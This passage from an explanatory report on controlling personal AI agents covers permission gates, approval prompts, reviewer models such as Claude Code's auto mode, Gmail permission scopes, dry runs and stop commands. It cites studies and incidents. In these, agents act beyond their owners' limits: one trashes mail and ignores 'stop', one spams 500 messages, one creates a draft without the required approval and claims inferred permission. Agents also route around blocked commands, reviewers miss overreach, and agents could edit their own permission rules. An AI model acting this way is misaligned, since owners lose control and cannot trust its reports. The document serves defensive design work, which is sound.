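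She accepts soft enforcement for policies that can't be defined exactly, but objects to enforcing exact rules by asking the model to comply, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her example is a deleted production database, apparently the Replit case. A written request takes almost no effort to write and can express any policy, so it is easy to mistake for a control. She doesn't object to such text as guidance for the model.

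The same sorting works for an owner's limits:

| Owner's limit | Exact test? | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Trash nothing without my approval" | Yes | An approval rule on every tool that can trash mail |
| "Never spend more than $500" | Yes, if the call states the amount | A rule that denies larger payments |
| "Don't email clients without asking" | Only with a list of clients | An approval rule that compares recipients with the list |
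| "Post nothing embarrassing" | No | The model's judgement |

Owners can sometimes replace a vague limit with a broader, exact one. No program can recognise an embarrassing post, but a permission rule can hold every public post for approval. Such a rule would have given the operator of the agent that posted about Scott Shambaugh a chance to read the post before it appeared. It might not have prevented the post, since the operator had told the agent to stop asking. The rule also delays harmless posts, and its value depends largely on how carefully owners answer the approval requests.

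Limits that look exact can also be partly vague. In the airline test, the policy required the customer's confirmation before a change. If each change needs its own "yes", the agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has just announced, the figure falls to 36.8%. An owner's instruction to "ask me first" is ambiguous in the same way, so whoever writes the hook has to decide how many actions one "yes" can cover. The mail hook above asks about each batch of up to twenty messages.

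### Other tools and editable rules

A check on one tool does not restrict another tool that can do the same thing. In OpenClaw, for example, the tools for writing files and for applying patches can both change a file, and denying the first leaves the second available. The developers therefore advise owners who want to prevent all file changes to deny the whole group of file tools.

In Yu and colleagues' retail results, 40 violations passed the gate, 14 of which involved missing confirmations. Nine of the 14 were calls to the tool for changing a customer's address, which the system had left out of its confirmation rule. Four more were changes that followed such a call on the same approval, so this one omission accounted for 13 violations. Another 21 violations fell under two clauses that the system had never turned into rules. In nearly all of these cases, the gate applied its rules correctly,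 but the rules were incomplete.

An owner can reduce such gaps by starting from the effect to prevent, such as "mail leaves the inbox", and listing every tool that could cause it. A gate that denies any tool call not covered by a rule is safer than one that allows it, because forgetting a tool then causes an inconvenience instead of a loss. Limits set in the mail account itself apply no matter which tool the agent uses.

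A permission rule is not enforced if the agent can edit it. If the agent's tools can change the settings that hold the owner's rules, the limit depends on the model's compliance, just as a line in AGENTS.md does. The rules need to be stored where the agent has no write access, and changes to them should require the owner's approval.

In July, OpenClaw kept its shell approval rules in a plain file on the owner's computer. It now keeps them in a database, which the harness checks again just before it launches an approved command. The repeated check helps when an owner withdraws a permission at the last moment, but moving the rules does not by itself determine who can change them. The developers write that approvals "reduce accidental execution risk" and do not make files read-only. If an agent has unrestricted access to the computer that holds its rules, the owner cannot rely on those rules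 being enforced.

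## Asking the owner to confirm

An "ask" rule passes the decision to the owner, so its effectiveness depends on the owner's answers. If the owner taps "Allow" without reading the requests, the rule doesn't block any actions.

### Who decides to ask

When an owner writes "confirm with me first", whether the agent asks depends on the model. If it does ask, the harness passes the question on like any other reply and doesn't record that an answer is due. Nothing stops the model from acting before the owner answers, as the agent did in one of Wang and colleagues' staged clean-ups.

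With a permission gate, the harness does the asking and holds the call until a person answers.

Questions from the model are still useful because they can cover decisions that no rule identifies. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites, including OpenAI's Operator. Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as placing an order, but participants were frustrated when an agent picked among several valid options without consulting them. A program that can recognise an order can't easily detect that the owner wanted to choose what went into it.

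Owners can't always tell from the settings which kind of confirmation they have. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's record of the tool call carried a marker that no approval was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. That reply is no better evidence than the one Yue got from her agent, but the marker shows that something other than the user had approved the call. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

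A draft does little harm, but an owner who sees "Needs approval" may expect the agent to wait for approval before every action.

### What a useful request shows

The owner often has to decide from a few lines on a phone. They can't judge a request that reads only "Allow the mail tool to run?" For a deletion, the request should include the number of messages, their senders and subjects, and whether they will go to the trash or be permanently deleted. For an email, it should include the recipient's address, the text and any attachments.

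Some products come close to this. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, a reporter had ChatGPT send an email. The request had a "Details" button that opened the exact message, and the reporter read it before clicking "Allow", but an owner could click "Allow" without opening the message.

The harness should build the confirmation request from the arguments of the tool call and leave out the model's account of it. A model that has misunderstood its job will describe the call according to that misunderstanding, for example as "clearing the old mail you asked me to remove". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews tool calls. Its designers withheld the agent's own messages from it because an agent can produce persuasive justifications, such as a claim that the user had already implicitly approved the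 action. Such justifications would presumably persuade an owner in a hurry just as easily.

If the owner doesn't answer a request for confirmation, the agent should treat the silence as a "no". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a logic common to the major platforms, in which the agent pauses before any consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. OpenClaw's time limit on plugin requests works this way. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it stops altogether after repeated blocks because it has nobody to ask. The drawback is unfinished work, since an agent that needs one answer at 1 a.m. may have done nothing more by morning.

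Not every action needs the owner's confirmation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests scaling oversight to impact, so that low-risk navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions need a preview or explicit approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the interface researcher Yan (2026) proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, which then go ahead unless the user cancels them. That would suit archiving a newsletter but not emailing a landlord, because a sent email can't be taken back.

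### How carefully people answer

Anthropic's engineering post reports that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve, so these rates alone don't show that people are careless.

To test how people respond to dangerous requests, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved more than four in five dangerous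 commands even early in a session.

The testers had little to lose, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own projects. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic review the default. Users working on their own files may do better, though the 97% is no evidence that they do.

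Users also find ways to stop the requests. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without asking. For 5% of users the rule covered any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes approving the same harmless update to a project tracker every time and asks for a setting that would require confirmation only for destructive actions. The request is sensible, but such a setting is also how an owner ends up with a broad permission and forgets about it.

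Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In this model, asking a tiring reviewer to approve too many actions can make an agent less safe, and an attacker could exploit this by flooding the owner with requests.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

People seem to look harder at plans than at individual requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a user may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous. Still, a plan shows the whole job at once, while repeated requests to trash twenty messages look much the same.

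Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who did not run the compaction experiments, tested this more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. They had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person had to follow along. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared on screen. No strategy was rated best on every subjective measure.

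The participants' comments suggest this was because stepping in depended on whether the risky moment seemed to call for a decision, as well as on the controls they had. This fits Yue's case. She could see her agent's commands scrolling past and objected within minutes, but a plan listing "trash everything older than 15 February" would have reached her before the agent trashed the first message.

Better displays may not be enough either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the view of an agent's steps. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

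### When users write the rules

If people answer requests badly, an owner might do better to decide in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day, with an inbox to sort in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and wrapping up in the evening.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for:

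- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages
- posting publicly that the user was travelling

Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or denied every action. In the second, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight run, and passed ten to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

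| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The assistant finished nearly all the required work under every design.

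The rules participants chose explain much of this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Under an "ask" rule, the participant decides each time, so participants were asked about 199 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group and approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

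Private information is the clearest example. Both actions in that category were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any useful work. Ten people chose "never", 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". They couldn't have known what would happen that day, and in ordinary life an assistant might have good reason to open a bank statement. In the other three categories, a "never" rule would have blocked useful work, because the assistant also had to pay for the ride and trash a promotional email.

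It is harder to explain why these participants approved so much more when asked. Selection explains part of the gap, since the people most opposed to an action had often set "never" and so received no request. But it can't explain why 148 of the 245 unrequested actions (60%) ran in this group, because the 245 include the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have just set a rule feel that the safeguard is already in place. That can't be tested with Yan's data, and participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs.

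Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Almost everyone approved the call to the airport, which is the kind of thing a helpful assistant might do. Excluding that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern doesn't depend on it. There is also some evidence that people went against their own wishes. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group was asked to approve something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, since seeing that travel insurance costs $12 is different from considering "an optional add-on" in the abstract.

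### How far to trust the study

Yan's single-author study was a simulation in which nobody's money or mail was at stake. Participants took about eight seconds per decision when they approved every action. Someone deciding about their own bank account might take longer, or might decide much faster after several months with an agent.

Recruitment is a more serious problem. The software first assigned people to the three designs at random, which left 16 usable participants in the rules design and 34 and 44 in the other two. Yan then recruited only for the rules design, so 19 of its 35 participants were not randomly assigned. The result is similar without them, with the rules group blocking 25.0 points less than the group that approved every action (9.8 to 40.2).

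The original sample was split unevenly, though, with 34, 44 and 16 people across the three designs. If each design had an equal chance, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tries. People may have abandoned the rules version more often, perhaps because it began with an extra form, and those who stayed may have been unusually easy-going.

The automatic reviewer in the study was also better than a real one is likely to be, because it referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant. Participants then approved 46.1% of them. The result shows how much protection is lost when a reviewer flags the right action but leaves the decision to a person. It is weak evidence about automatic review itself.

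Yan had predicted that rules would save time and match people's earlier preferences better than automatic review did. The data supported neither prediction, which suggests that the study wasn't set up to produce the result Yan wanted.

### Sorting tools by consequence

Enforcing a rule like "never delete anything" also requires software that can tell which tools delete things. For the simulated day, Yan categorized every action by hand. A working system would have to do this for tools written by strangers, so Yan built software that gives a model each tool's name, description and list of inputs and asks it to label what the tool can do.

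Three people independently labelled 120 tools to provide the correct answers. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's main label agreed with theirs 90% of the time, and its full set of labels 69% of the time. Simulated "never" rules then missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the rest. Sending the model's least confident answers to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

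Many of the tools were chosen to be difficult, so an ordinary set might give fewer errors. On the other hand, the model judged each tool in general and never saw an actual call, and Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. The model also labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and its action labels for five of them varied between attempts. Yan concludes that the sorter isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. An owner with a dozen tools would be safer going through the list by hand once.

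### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests to the user with a review by another model. Tool calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. For the rest, the reviewing model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the calls that fail. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

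After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and the harness brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In Yan's version, the reviewer instead passed everything doubtful to a person.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the reviewer let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees.

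For a personal agent, the reasons for the misses matter more than the rate. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one, the reviewer took a user's instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Yue's agent may have made a similar mistake by extending permission for one inbox to another. A reviewer that reads the owner's original messages could still find a limit that compaction had removed from the agent's context, but one that reads only the compacted version would miss it too.

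*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, run in April 2026. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to manage software systems in which the user's aim is clear but how far the agent may go is not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

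Much of that came from auto mode's design rather than the reviewer's judgement. Edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode lets through unreviewed, made up 36.8% of the actions. Agents turned to such edits when the usual command was unavailable, and on clean-up tasks auto mode missed 92.9% of the bad actions. Among the 160 actions the reviewer saw, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the good ones.

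Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% contradicts the company's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary coding, but owners often make vague requests, for which the higher figure is more relevant. "Tidy up my inbox", for example, leaves the agent to decide how far to go. The company has since strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate on one set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Nobody seems to have rerun AmPermBench on the newer version.

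In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Using both would have blocked 89.6%, so the testers added almost no protection against those commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed. Willison (2026) wrote that he would like to believe a related claim, that none of 720 planted instructions succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but wanted more independent confirmation. The other results also need independent confirmation,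 because Anthropic, which sells the reviewer, commissioned or ran nearly all of the tests.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ask

In Michael and Roesner's tests, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required the user to approve every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance. OpenAI has since loosened this. Its help pages now list four levels for connected apps such as Gmail:

| Setting | What ChatGPT does without asking |
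|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Reads information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Reads, and makes changes classed as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Everything the app supports |

ChatGPT uses the "Allow low-risk actions" setting unless the user or their organisation has chosen another, according to OpenAI. Under this setting, higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied", so OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT will ask before sending every email. An owner who wants to be asked every time should choose "Allow read actions", which makes ChatGPT ask before any change, according to OpenAI's page for administrators. Another OpenAI page says the request can include an "Always allow" button alongside "Deny" and "Allow once", so an owner can undo a strict setting with one tap.

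Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT's agent mode, which uses a web browser on a remote computer. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required. Operator, an older OpenAI product, was stricter. It asked for confirmation before consequential actions, declined some high-risk tasks, and required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email.

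Claude is moving from asking users to confirm actions to reviewing those actions automatically. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A 22 October 2026 update to Anthropic's post announces the same change for new sessions in most Claude apps, including those for everyday work. An automated check will let safe actions go ahead and block risky ones without asking the user. Users can still choose a different mode.

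Gemini was the most cautious in TechRadar's test. When the reporter asked it to send an email, it replied that it couldn't send messages directly.

### What each approach costs

The table applies the rates from these studies to a hypothetical agent that takes 1,000 actions, ten of which the owner would forbid. The rates come from different tasks and different people, so the results give only a rough idea of scale.

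| Approach | Requests to the owner | Forbidden actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time, with answers like those in Yan's simulation | 1,000 | 4 |
| Ask every time, with answers like those of Anthropic's testers | 1,000 | 9 |
| A second model blocks, with Anthropic's miss rate | Almost none | 2 |
| A second model blocks, with the miss rate in Ji and colleagues' test | Almost none | 8 |
| A second model refers doubtful actions to the owner, as in Yan's simulation | About 280 | 5 |
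| The owner's rules, as Yan's participants wrote them | About 480 | 6 |
| A "never" rule, with tools sorted by Yan's model | None | 1 |

Asking every time leaves the final decision to the owner, who knows best what they want. The argument against it is that people judge the requests poorly. Yan's participants did much better than the paid testers, perhaps because plain descriptions of everyday actions are easier to judge than shell commands. But seven of the 18 actions they judged were unrequested, so they had many chances to notice one. A real owner would see a bad request once in a hundred or less often, which is closer to the testers' situation.

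Automatic review isn't subject to fatigue and takes almost none of the owner's time. But it is weakest at judging what the owner meant, which is what defines a personal limit. It also shifts decisions from the owner to the company's model, often without showing the owner what was decided. Michael and Roesner's main criticism of the commercial agents was that users must choose between constant approval requests and a reviewer they can't inspect or control.

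A rule set in advance does best in the table, but only if it forbids the action outright. Such a rule also stops some useful work, since the sorting errors alone would block about 40 of the 990 harmless actions, compared with about four for the second model. Most people in the only study that offered rules set in advance declined to commit to them, though they might accept narrower ones. In Yan's simulated day, "never post publicly" would have stopped one unrequested action without blocking any requested message, and a participant might have found it easier to accept than "never send or publish anything". Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on the owner's past answers, for example by allowing further messages to someone the owner has approved several times.

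A fixed rule is the safest choice for exact limits on actions that the owner can't undo, and the owner should write it before the agent starts work. A second model is a reasonable check on the many routine actions that no rule covers, provided that it blocks questionable actions and doesn't just pass them on. The agent can then save its requests to the owner for actions the owner sometimes wants, such as an email to a new client. Sending fewer requests won't by itself make people read them, since Yan's rule-writers saw fewer requests than the people who approved everything and refused fewer of the bad ones. Wording and timing matter too, and a request for a whole plan may get more scrutiny than one for a single step.

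## Drafts, dry runs, account permissions and stop commands

A permission rule fails when its author forgot to cover a tool, and an approval request fails when the owner taps "Allow" without reading it. The owner's losses then depend on what the agent's accounts permit and how soon someone can stop the run or undo its effects.

### Dry runs

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. Yue in effect asked her agent for one, but its mail program ran the trash commands anyway.

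That program was gog, an open-source command-line tool for Gmail and other Google services, which the OpenClaw project now publishes. According to OpenClaw, its `--dry-run` option prints the intended actions "where a command supports planning", so an owner has to check whether a particular command does. Its `--force` option confirms a destructive operation in advance. The agent writes the command line, so it can add `--force` or leave out `--dry-run`. Gog's instructions for agents, in a copy on the skill directory SkillsMP, sensibly tell the model to try a dry run first and to use `--force` only if the user asked for that exact change, but these are also prompt-level instructions.

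Even if the agent does a dry run, the plan can change before the agent carries it out. Suppose the owner reads a plan at breakfast to trash everything in the inbox older than 30 days, and approves it in the evening. If the agent then repeats the search, it will also trash messages that passed the 30-day mark during the day, which the owner never saw. The agent could also write a slightly different search the second time. To prevent this, the tool has to save the plan and carry out only what it saved:

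```
plan(search):
    find the matching messages
    save their ID numbers as plan 17
    show plan 17 to the owner
apply(plan number):
    if the owner has not approved this plan: refuse
    if any message in it has changed since: refuse
    trash exactly the messages in the plan
```

The model passes only the plan's number, so it can request plan 17 but can't alter the list. This works only if the agent has no other way to trash mail.

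Parts of gog come close to this. Its command for merging duplicate contacts only previews the changes by default, and a script can limit the real run to contacts someone has already reviewed. For Google Docs, OpenClaw's *gogcli v0.25.0* added saved batches of edits. Each batch is locked to one revision of the document, and gog normally submits either all of its edits or none. The documentation doesn't describe an equivalent for trashing mail.

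A dry run must also apply the same checks as the real command. OpenClaw's *gogcli v0.34.1* changed gog so that a block on sending takes effect before a dry run ends. Before that, a dry run could apparently show an email as ready to send when the real command would have failed. Similarly, OpenClaw's approval requests for some shell commands could leave out part of the command on the owner's screen. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.24-beta.1, according to the February release notes (OpenClaw (2026)).

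### Drafts and no-send modes

For a single email, a draft serves as a dry run. The agent writes the message, the owner reads it in the mail program, and it goes out only if the owner presses Send.

The owner still needs a way to stop the agent from sending the draft. In *feat(gmail): add --gmail-no-send flag for agent safety*, the GitHub user veteranbv proposed such a block for gog, citing Yue's case as the reason. Veteranbv wrote that Yue's problem was deletion, but an agent that loses its instructions to compaction could just as easily send mail. The proposed switch blocks four commands: two that send a new email, one that sends an existing draft, and one that replies to many messages at once. Gog now has the switch as a command-line option and an environment setting.

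veteranbv's claim that this makes sending "impossible, full stop" is too strong. The proposal leaves gog's forwarding and filter commands working, so an agent might still arrange for mail to leave the account. An agent with a shell could also run gog with the setting changed, or use a different program with the same login.

OpenClaw's *gogcli v0.15.0* let owners build a stricter copy of gog for agents, with the permitted commands fixed inside it. According to gog's *safety profiles*, a forbidden command in such a copy fails before the program contacts Google, even if the agent adds an option that would normally enable it. The copy also leaves forbidden commands out of its help text, so the model is less likely to try them. But the restrictions apply only to that copy, so an agent that can install the ordinary version and use the stored login can send mail again.

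### Gmail's permission scopes

Google can enforce a limit no matter which program the agent uses. When an owner connects a program to Gmail, Google shows the permissions the program is requesting, called scopes. If the owner agrees, the program receives a token, a digital key that works only for those permissions. Neither compaction nor a model's misreading of its instructions can expand them.

Google describes the main scopes as follows:

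| Scope | What a program can do | Can it send? |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | View messages and settings | No |
| `gmail.metadata` | View labels and headers, but not message text | No |
| `gmail.labels` | View and edit labels | No |
| `gmail.insert` | Add messages to the mailbox | No |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters | Not directly |
| `gmail.send` | Send mail | Yes |
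| `gmail.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail | Yes |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, write, send and trash mail, but not permanently delete it | Yes |
| `mail.google.com` | All of this, plus permanent deletion | Yes |

None of these scopes is limited to drafts. Despite its name, `gmail.compose` also allows sending, according to Google's description. Verdent's *gmail mcp server*, a software company's setup guide, recommends the scope for creating drafts "without sending", but elsewhere describes it as "Create and send drafts", in line with Google.

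A program with only `gmail.insert` might be able to leave a message among the owner's drafts without being able to send it. An entry from March 2015 in Google's *Gmail API release notes* says that programs inserting a message can give it the DRAFT label. The entry doesn't establish that Gmail would treat the result as an ordinary draft, so an owner would have to test this first. A simpler option is to give the agent `gmail.readonly` and have it write its drafts in the chat. The owner then has to copy them into Gmail, but the agent can't send or trash anything through that token.

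Google has built a draft-only service another way, by limiting the tools it gives the agent. In April 2026 it released a preview of a Gmail server for AI agents that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to other services. *Gmail MCP Server* (2026), from Drag, a company that sells Gmail software, lists ten tools on it, for reading mail, handling labels and creating drafts. None of them sends or deletes. The server uses the `gmail.compose` permission, which does allow sending, so an agent that reaches Gmail only through this server can't send, but another program holding the same token could. The draft tool can't add attachments, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*.

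Many owners probably grant more than they need. The standard Gmail permissions in OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026) are `gmail.modify` and two scopes for settings, so an agent using them can send and trash mail and change filters. The tool also offers narrower permissions for sending only, or for reading and sending. Connecting an agent to Gmail through IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older protocols that general-purpose mail programs use, grants even more. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts any use of these protocols under the `mail.google.com` scope, which includes the right to delete mail permanently.

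Withholding the right to delete mail permanently is probably the easiest improvement an owner can make. With `gmail.modify`, messages removed in a misjudged clean-up go to the trash, where the owner can still find them. If an agent tries a permanent deletion without the right scope, gog prints the command for requesting that scope. A person normally completes the request in a browser. An agent might be able to complete it alone if it controls a browser where the owner is logged in, so it should not have access to one.

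However, scopes are too coarse for many personal limits. An owner can't use them to allow email to a sister but forbid it to a landlord, or to allow twenty deletions but forbid three hundred.

### A separate account for the agent

An owner can also give the agent its own email address and forward mail to it when needed. The agent can then misuse only the mail it has received. Its replies come from its own address, so a clumsy message is less likely to be mistaken for one from the owner. The same approach works for messaging apps if the agent has its own phone number.

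The drawback is that the agent can't sort the owner's inbox, the task Yue wanted done. It can use forwarded copies to suggest which emails to archive, but the owner has to archive them.

The separation also depends on which logins are stored on the agent's computer. Gog can store several Google accounts, and a command can select one by its address. In the screenshots on Willison's page, Yue's agent wrote commands that set the account address. If the owner's login is stored there along with the agent's, only the text of the command determines which mailbox changes.

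### Five hundred iMessages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 to compile a daily news digest, then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account in Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. The Daily Star later wrote that the 500 went to random contacts, but Bloomberg doesn't give the number of messages those contacts received. The full article, reprinted in The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), includes no log and doesn't explain the cause.

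One possible cause is an echo, in which an agent connected to a messaging app receives its own outgoing message, treats it as new, replies to it, and then replies to that reply. OpenClaw strengthened its filter against this for iMessage in the February release. The same release stopped the agent's periodic background checks from messaging anyone by default. The release notes don't mention Boyd, so neither change establishes what happened to him.

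A cap on messages would have limited the damage whatever the cause. At five messages an hour, sending 500 would have taken just over four days, and Boyd would presumably have noticed long before the end. But a cap doesn't control what the messages say or who receives them, and one message to the wrong person can do more harm than a hundred to a spouse.

PolicyLayer, which sells a filter placed between an agent and Gmail, publishes a sample rule with this cap. The rule covers both sending a new email and sending an existing draft, so an agent can't avoid the cap by saving emails as drafts first. However, the rule is written separately for each tool, so an agent might send ten emails an hour if the two don't share a counter. The sample also allows any tool that it doesn't mention. An agent with iMessage as well as Gmail would need a counter covering both.

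A list of allowed recipients would have complemented the cap. If the agent could have messaged only Boyd and his wife, the random contacts would have received nothing, but the couple would still have received their 500 messages. In OpenClaw, such a list generally requires a hook.

OpenClaw has a setting that confines the agent to the messaging service where the conversation began. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, if the owner never chose a value, an upgraded installation follows a "new default" that leaves the setting off. This implies that the old default was stricter, so an owner who relied on it could lose that protection by upgrading.

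Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Bloomberg that the software wasn't finished. He attributed the main security breaches to users who don't read its guidelines, and said the project was for technically skilled people who understand the risks. But Boyd is a software engineer who later patched the code himself. A low cap that the owner must deliberately raise would also protect people who haven't read the guidelines.

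### Stopping a run

A limit on volume gives the owner time to intervene, which helps only if the intervention works. If the harness passes the word "stop" to the model as another instruction, the model may not follow it. A harness that recognises the word as a command ends the run itself, without relying on the model.

In February, OpenClaw's harness recognised six words as stop commands: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The command "/stop" also worked. The code, which appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, removed spaces around the message, ignored capital letters and compared the whole result with the list. A message that merely contained "stop" did not count, and "stop!" would have failed because the code kept the exclamation mark.

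| Yue's message | Old list | Version 2026.2.24-beta.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | Ordinary message | Ends the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | Ordinary message | Ends the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Ordinary message | Ends the run |

The version number corresponds to 24 February, the day after Yue's post. The new phrases match hers almost word for word, although neither the code nor the release notes mention her. The first version of the change left out "do not do that", and its tests checked that the phrase would not end a run. The release also recognised stop phrases followed by punctuation and added stop words in nine other languages.

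Yue's installation probably used the old list, in which case all three of her messages went to the model as conversation. By default, the current version of OpenClaw passes a message sent during a run to the model before its next step. In another mode, it holds the message until the run is over, when an objection would be useless. The screenshots don't show which happened to Yue's messages.

The new list is longer, but a message must still match an entry exactly, so "Stop deleting my emails" doesn't count as a stop command. OpenClaw's developers have a reason to be strict, since a harness that responded to "stop" anywhere in a message would end a run whenever the owner wrote "stop by the chemist's on Friday". The list also changes. The current documentation no longer includes "wait", so the harness may now treat it as an ordinary message when it comes from an owner who learned the command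 in February.

The "interrupt" setting would suit an owner whose agent is doing delicate work. Any new message ends the current run and starts another, so Yue's "Do not do that" would have stopped the clean-up and become the first message of a new run. But an idle remark would also end a long job.

OpenClaw's stop command ends the run, clears queued follow-up messages and stops sub-agents that the run launched. Programs that the agent has left running in the background need a separate command, which the documentation tells the owner to ask the agent to issue. An owner in Yue's position would have to ask the agent for help while it was ignoring them. If her agent had started its clean-up loop as a background program, a plain "stop" might have left it running.

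The same command can do something different in another agent. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* for the Hermes agent defines "/stop" as killing all running background processes, which OpenClaw's command does not do. An owner should therefore test the command on harmless jobs, including one that runs in the background, before relying on it.

Some controls block an action but leave the agent running. Nylas' *autonomous email agent*, a guide from a company that sells email software to developers, recommends a single switch that the program checks at the start of each cycle. With the switch off, the agent keeps reading mail but stops sending it. A cycle that has already passed the check could still finish, so a check just before each message would be safer. Yue could probably also have revoked gog's access from her phone, in her Google account's security settings. The agent would have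 kept issuing commands, but Google would have refused them.

### What the owner can undo

Stopping the agent leaves whatever it has already done, and some of that is much easier to reverse than the rest.

| Action | Who can reverse it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | The owner | Indefinitely |
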